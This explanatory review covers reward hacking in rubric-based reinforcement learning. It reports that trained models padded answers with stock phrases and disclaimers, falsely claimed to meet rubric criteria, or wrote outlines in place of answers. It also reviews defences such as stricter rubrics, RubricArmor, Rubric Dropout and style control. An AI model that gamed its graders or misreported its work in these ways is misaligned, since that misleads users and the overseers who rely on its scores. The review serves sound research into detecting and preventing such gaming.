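A reward that checks individual claims may have the opposite effect. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty for systematic hedging. It allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty, and each extra hedge multiplies the model's reward by e^−0.1, or about 0.905. A 270-word description with eight hedges has five too many, so it keeps about 61% of its reward. The designers may have worried that "possibly a dog" is harder to mark as false than "a dog". Like AutoIC, their program counts phrases from a list, whether or not a hedge is justified.

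### When the reward is a rubric

In rubric-based training, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met, as in the earlier washing-machine checklist:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. For a criterion that describes a fault, Mahmoud and colleagues use 1 − g instead of g.

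Here is a constructed rubric for reasoning depth, applied to an empty answer with three stock phrases and a sound answer with none:

| Criterion | Weight | Empty answer with phrases | Sound plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Offers a second perspective | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Names a tension | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Conclusion follows from the evidence | 4 | Not met | Met |
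| Score | | 6/10 = 0.6 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The empty answer scores higher even though the criterion for sound reasoning has twice the weight of any other. The example assumes the judge gives credit for phrases alone.

A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes two empty answers that each score 0.6 and two sound ones that each score 0.4. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the empty answers +1 and the sound ones −1. Training then makes the empty answers more likely and the sound ones less likely. Because of the division, the gap of 0.2 between the two kinds has as much influence here as a gap of 1 would.

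A sound answer with all three phrases would score 1, so the model doesn't have to give up reasoning to earn the highest reward. But the phrases are easier to learn. Suppose the model initially uses each phrase in 20% of its answers and reaches a sound conclusion in 50%. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. Using all three phrases in every answer would raise that to 0.80, while reaching a sound conclusion in 60% of answers would raise it only to 0.36.

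*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the same argument about cheap and difficult criteria, and tests it on medical advice. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | About +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
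| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

An answer could therefore drop its most important advice, mention one more item and score higher. But naming only the topic earned no points, which is a reason to doubt that the barest phrases would raise the score. "Others would argue" names no person and no argument, so it is closer to naming a topic than to naming an item. "Cardiologists would argue for a scan" might score better, even without a reason.

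The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubrics of this kind. Its score on criteria written for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training did not use fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury a referral in verbose text.

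Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' scores, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria so that several had to be met at once recovered about a third of the loss. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that adding up points lets easy ones make up for a missing essential one.

The effect of rubric training on answer quality varied by field. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%, but both preferred the trained model for creative writing and general dialogue.

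### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In the constructed example, the fault could lie with the judge for accepting an empty phrase or with the rubric for requiring so little. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate these problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

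A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers separately and had no influence on the training. In an initial check, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were overly generous grades.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They then calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of those criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

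| Field | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. When the researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by about the same amount, so the first model's small size was not the cause.

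Part of the rise may come from how the rate works. Once a model stops improving, the judge has little real progress to credit, so its random errors make up a larger share of the new credit. However, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge finished at 0.316.

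This did not show up in GPT-4o-mini's own scores, which kept rising, but the researchers found a sign of it in the trained model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same text without seeing the rubric. Across the four main runs, this measure rose and stalled almost in step with the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97.

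The panel can be wrong too. GPT-OSS-120B matched the verdicts of human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit in the right-hand column may have been deserved. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by the kind of mistake the judge had made:

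- In 36.0%, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, such as a missing explanation.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, instead of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

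A paradox phrase could trigger any of them. Suppose a criterion for the washing-machine question requires the answer to explain how the tension between price and reliability affects the advice. The answer with added markers says only that "there is a real tension between the two options". A judge might give credit for mentioning the tension and overlook the missing effect on the advice. The judge might also infer that the tension is between price and reliability, or accept any kind of tension. The study covers medical and scientific content and doesn't report how often such phrases were involved, so it shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is for markers.

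### Better rubric scores for worse answers

Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem with the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers to 500 questions with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

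| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may have happened because presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, had 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to how many presence-based criteria an answer met.

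Scores rose most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The original model met 25.6% of these criteria and the trained model met 60.4%, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. This result is the study's closest parallel to markers of depth. Careful writers include disclaimers, like hedges, where they are needed, but a model can learn to add them everywhere.

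The prompt for the judges without a rubric still included instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Other instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Training lowered the overall rating there only from 4.64 to 4.41.

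This comparison is consistent with the idea that the rubrics' emphasis caused some of the harm, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not retrain the model on rubrics with different weights. Others have since tried to make rubrics harder to exploit, for instance by hiding some criteria at each training step (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) or by repairing the rubric before training (*RubricArmor*, 2026).

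### Answers that only claim to meet the rubric

A model can also learn to say that its answer includes content that it leaves out. Wang, Shi and colleagues found this in *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), which compares two ways of preparing a model for rubric training. In both, a larger model with access to the rubric acts as a teacher. The student model either learns to copy the teacher's finished answers, or writes its own and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Training then continues with rubric rewards from a judge model, Qwen3-32B.

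One question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. A model that had started by copying answers wrote that its response was "at least 7000 words long", that it covered the full derivation and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The response did not contain the derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. A model that had learned from the teacher's probabilities wrote out explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

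To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues searched for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance and had the same judge regrade the answers that contained them. The new instructions told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text from the answer. A separate check then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The researchers did something similar for a second run, described below, in which the model produced outlines instead of answers:

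| Preparation before rubric training | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from the teacher's probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Copying answers, with new instructions for the teacher | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The first model's score fell by more than half. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and the check on quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect the missing content when instructed to look for it.

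The small drop in the second row is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge regraded only flagged answers, so we can't tell whether the stricter instructions would also have lowered the scores of good answers. The results also vary between tests. In the study's main comparison on the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with instructions to ignore unsupported claims. Models prepared by copying still scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on their size, compared with 0.735 and 0.829 for the alternative. Either the models prepared by copying were making fewer empty claims or GPT-4o-mini was missing many of them.

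The habit may have started with the teacher. It was instructed to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but some of its answers may have claimed to meet the criteria anyway. The student could have copied these claims, and rubric training would then have reinforced them.

In the run with new instructions, the researchers told the teacher to write a complete answer and said nothing about maximising the score. The student then learned a different trick, which was to outline what an answer should cover instead of writing one. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation" and listed other points, but discussed none of them itself. It received 30 points out of 30. To find such outlines, the researchers flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss"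 or "Provide", though this rule can also catch legitimate advice.

The reward stops helping once most answers get full marks. In the first run, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric score could not distinguish real answers from empty ones.

Claims of compliance are about the grade rather than the subject, so they are not markers of depth. But a phrase that merely asserts a paradox would exploit the same weakness in a judge, because it also names what the criterion requires without supplying it.

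### How quickly training finds a rewarded phrase

This process is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows in advance which phrases a judge favours. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around this by creating the preference themselves. They added 0.5 to the judge's normal score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They then trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, with one feature per run.

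The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers suggest that the features in the other two were so rare in the model's answers that training had little to reinforce.

They also measured how closely each feature went with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. Their measure was an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction-following data, the features that went with success most closely were the ones the model exploited soonest:

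| Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The three health runs with exploitation followed the same pattern. This is probably because training on real quality already makes a feature more common if good answers tend to contain it, so more answers receive the bonus.

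Phrases that mark depth should have high odds ratios, because careful writers use them more often. In the constructed example of 100 essays, a phrase appeared in 70% of deep essays and 20% of shallow ones, so its odds ratio was (0.7/0.3) / (0.2/0.8) = 9.3. If the pattern extends that far, a model would start to exploit such a phrase very early. But this extrapolates far beyond the six runs, whose ratios were close to 1, and the features in those runs also differed in other ways.

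Exploiting the bonus could also make a model worse at its task. On an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised the score to 33.3, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

Because the researchers planted the preference, their results show how a model responds to a biased judge, but not which biases real judges have. Kasat and colleagues' "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis is that ordinary training has already had this kind of effect on moral language. Shan and Shao consider it established that models over-optimise imperfect scores, but describe the claim that models exploit a rubric's wording as their own synthesis of the literature.

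No known study has trained a model on a criterion such as "names a tension" and then counted the paradox phrases in its output. Adding a reward bonus for the phrase "both are true at once" during training would show how quickly a model starts using it.

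## Changes to rubrics and graders that reduce the effect

A rubric could give points for explaining what a tension changes instead of for naming it. AP History readers already follow a similar rule, under which a mere phrase does not earn the complexity point. Developers can also vary the criteria during training or adjust the results for style. They can combine any of these changes with a stronger judge or with instructions to quote supporting text, both of which reduced undeserved credit in the training experiments.

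### Criteria that a bare phrase does not meet

A judge can tick "acknowledges other perspectives" as soon as it finds "others would argue". A stricter version requires a reason for the other view and an explanation of how that reason affects the advice. Here are two invented answers to the question about the washing machine:

> Answer A: Repair the machine, because that saves £330. Others would argue for a new one, and both views have merit.
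>
> Answer B: Repair the machine, because that saves £330. But if the worn bearings fail within two years and eight months, a new machine at £45 a year would have been cheaper.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: acknowledges other perspectives | 3 | Met | Met, if the judge follows the argument |
| Rewritten, part 1: gives a reason for choosing another option | 1 | Not met | Met |
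| Rewritten, part 2: explains when that reason would change the advice, or why it doesn't | 2 | Not met | Met |

Under the original criterion, Answer A gets all 3 points, while Answer B gets 3 or 0 depending on whether the judge looks for a stock phrase. Under the rewritten criterion, A gets 0 and B gets 3.

The same approach works for "acknowledges uncertainty". The new criteria would require an answer to identify the uncertain claim, give the reason for the doubt, and explain what would change if the claim were false. Answer B meets all three, since it states that it is unclear how long the bearings will last, that they are already worn, and that an early failure would make the repair the more expensive choice. The sentence "It may be that repairing the machine is the better choice" meets the first criterion at most.

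The separate parts of the rewritten version are important. In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, 32.9% of undeserved credit came from judges who accepted one element of a criterion that required two. Another 16.6% came from judges who accepted a claim without the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. A single criterion such as "mentions another view and explains how it affects the advice" would make both mistakes more likely.

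But awarding points separately lets a writer collect the easy ones and skip the rest. Grouping criteria partly fixed this problem in the earlier medical study. A rubric could have the judge assess each part separately but award the 3 points only if the answer meets both.

A rubric can also penalize empty qualification. Suppose we add a fault with a weight of 1 to the two rewritten parts: "mentions another view or a doubt without giving any reason for it". An answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault, so Answer B now scores 4/4 and Answer A scores 0/4. The first sentence of either answer scores 1/4 on its own, so adding the stock sentence, which used to earn full marks, now lowers the score by 0.25.

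*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such criteria. It had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question and label them "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall", the last for mistakes to avoid. But writing specific criteria takes extra work, as *Rubric Dropout* points out, and they are hard to produce in bulk. Someone has to know about the bearings to write a good criterion about them, and one of the training sets in *Rubric Dropout* has more than 29,000 questions.

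No known experiment has measured how much this kind of rewriting reduces the credit that stock phrases earn. The worked example also assumes that the judge can tell an actual reason from a phrase that only suggests there is one.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Writers often can't see the holes in their own rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automatic system, RubricArmor, that looks for them by attacking the rubric. It works in rounds:

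1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
2. A judge grades the answer with the rubric. If it gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks whether the fault is real and serious.
3. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

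In one example, the rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. In another example, a criterion required a definition of convergence but did not state the correct definition, and a wrong definition passed.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs where one answer in each pair was known to be better. With rubrics that a language model had written in one attempt, the judge chose correctly 70.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. With repaired rubrics, it chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

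The benefit depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose rubrics had fewer flaws to fix.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on a general benchmark rose from 28.9% before training to 33.6% with RubricArmor, but only to 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics.

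The main drawback is that each question can require up to seven rounds of language model calls, although more than half of the questions needed fewer. Developers run this process once, before training starts.

RubricArmor may still miss phrases that inflate reasoning scores, because it counts an attack only if the answer substantially fails the task. Answer A recommends a sensible option and adds an empty sentence, so the second judge could find no serious failure and leave "acknowledges other perspectives" in place. The same language model also serves as the attacker, the second judge and the repairer, so all three may mistake the same phrase for reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

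### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the wording of the criteria alone and changes which ones count. At each training step, a program drops a random share of them and scores every answer to a question on the rest:

R = (m₁w₁g₁ + m₂w₂g₂ + … + mₙwₙgₙ) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ)

As before, w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 if the judge marks it as met. The new term m is 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. A trick that satisfies one or two criteria therefore no longer raises the score at every step.

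The earlier rubric for reasoning depth shows what this can and can't do. It had three criteria that a phrase could meet (weight 2 each) and one for sound reasoning (weight 4), and the empty answer beat the sound one by 0.6 to 0.4. The program always keeps at least three criteria, so here it can drop only one:

- If it drops one of the three phrase criteria, both answers score 4/8 = 0.5, and training learns nothing from comparing them.
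- If it drops the criterion for sound reasoning, the empty answer scores 6/6 = 1 and the sound one scores 0.

With dropout, on average one step in four favours the empty answer, instead of every step, so the exploitation is slowed but not reversed. The paper's mathematics also implies this, because on average, before the rewards are standardised, dropout only shrinks the difference between two answers' points. The researchers suggest that dropout helps by adding noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion, but they treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

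To measure the effect, researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Claude costs 20 times as much, which is why developers rarely use such a judge for every training answer. Without dropout, Claude's scores for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 points to 44. If GPT-4o-mini were just more generous by a fixed amount, the gap would have stayed the same.

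These are the largest model's averages for steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: gap between judges | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

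Dropout takes one line of code and requires no extra grading. It helped much more in science than in medicine, and a large gap remained in both. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at that point would have helped more than dropout did. But a developer who sees only the training judge's rising scores wouldn't know when to stop.

Dropping too many criteria lowers the score. With about 60% of the medical criteria removed, the stronger judge's score fell to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout. Results for the smaller models were mixed, and nearly every figure comes from a single training run.

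Several criteria in a rubric may also reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward sounding balanced and the program drops each with a probability of 0.5, all three disappear together only one time in eight (0.5³). A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the reward disappears half the time. Block Dropout raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

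### Style control

Another approach accepts that graders respond to style and tries to subtract the effect afterwards. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people vote for the better of two answers by anonymous language models. The site ranks the models by estimating a skill score for each one from the votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation:

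P(A beats B) = logistic(skill difference + weight × style difference)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). For length, the style difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Headings, bold type and lists each have a similar term. The regression can estimate the weights because the same two models' answers differ in length and formatting from one question to the next.

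Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and its answers are always three times as long. The total inside the brackets must be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The style difference is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so if the weight on length, estimated from votes involving other models, is 1, length contributes 0.5. The skill difference is therefore 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win only about 48% of the time.

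After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard, where similar controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Arena still uses style control in 2026, according to its *FAQ*. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced two more terms in the same calculation for some votes. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other corrects for the advantage a model has when a model from the same developer wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In August 2025, the site stopped using style control by default for answers based on web searches because style had different effects there, according to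 LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The method can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is correct, but longer answers are more often correct. The regression doesn't include correctness, so it gives length a positive weight. Models that write long, correct answers then lose credit they deserve. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn of this and give the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

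On Scale AI's leaderboard, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so the company controlled for loading time. On its own, that control moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that people associate a long wait with careful work. But Claude models with extended thinking also beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions, so the control may also have removed some of the preference for better answers.

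None of these controls covers the markers of reasoning depth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji count and five levels of sentiment, but not for hedges or perspective phrases. Developers could count these too, although a control covers only the features that somebody has thought to include. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) raised language-model judges' scores with style edits that style control did not catch.

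Style control is also a tool for ranking models from thousands of votes. It doesn't make the grade of a single essay more accurate or change what a rubric rewards during training.

### The cost to honest uncertainty

A grader that penalizes hedges may lower the scores of writers who are right to be unsure. EMBER showed that many judges already mark down correct answers that contain hedges, and a deduction for empty qualification could add a second penalty. The rewritten rubric would deduct points even for an accurate hedge such as "the bearings may fail within two years", because the hedge gives no reason for the doubt.

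It would be safer to deduct points when the stated confidence doesn't fit the evidence. One criterion could penalise doubt about something the evidence settles, such as the result of a subtraction, and another could penalise certainty about something the evidence leaves open. The judge would then need the evidence as well as the answer.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a blanket penalty can go wrong. One of its tasks required a single probability, without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but also required the answer to be faithful to a set of documents. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they could not support such a probability.

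A Claude model wrote a rubric for this task with 15 points for giving one number, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for answering 0.0%, on the mistaken grounds that an absence of trials means a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the documents did not support any figure scored 36.

The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 tasks in which the honest answer was to admit that the evidence was insufficient. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer designed to score highly. An unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one under 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. These rates are rough because they depend on how the researchers set up the model that checked for unsupported claims. On a harder set of 45 tasks, three setups gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for one model's rubrics,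 even though the rubrics, answers and scores were the same.

On those 45 tasks, a generic rubric that favoured decisive answers failed 64% of the time. Rubrics never failed when they were based on a list of which claims the evidence supported and which it did not. The model checking the answers used the same lists, which makes this result weaker evidence. Still, it suggests that a rubric can avoid penalising honest uncertainty if its writer first works out what the evidence supports. Telling the models to guard against overclaiming when they wrote their rubrics did not solve the problem.

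The opposite mistake is to reward every admission of doubt. Qin and colleagues therefore include 48 tasks with well-supported answers, 36 of which resemble the impossible ones, to help reveal rubrics that reward refusals too readily. They also had to correct one of their own lists, which had accepted "No, it does not reduce mortality" as a cautious answer to a question about vitamin D, although the evidence was too weak to support a firm no.

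Of these remedies, only rewriting the criteria can reward a justified hedge while denying credit for an empty one, provided the judge can tell them apart. Short answers may still score poorly under the rewritten criteria because they have little room to explain a doubt.

RubricArmor searches for bad answers that score too high, so its attacker would not look for good answers marked down by a criterion that penalises all hedges. The reviewer model might notice such a criterion, but only while checking a repair to something else. Yang and colleagues found a related problem when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them. On one set of difficult chat questions, the resulting repairs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, which they attribute to rubrics that penalised valid answers.

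Rubric Dropout doesn't single out hedges, so it adds no new penalty for them, but it also doesn't remove any bias against hedging that the judge already has. Some evidence suggests that it preserves useful caveats. On the science benchmark's criteria about limitations, the stronger judge passed 52.4% of the largest model's answers without dropout and 64.8% when the program dropped about half the criteria. The next-largest model showed no such gain.

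Adding a term for hedges to style control could help honest writers. If voters or judges marked hedges down on average, the regression would give hedging a negative weight, and models that hedge would recover some of the score they lost. But the adjustment would be the same whether a model wrote "may" about the bearings or about the subtraction.
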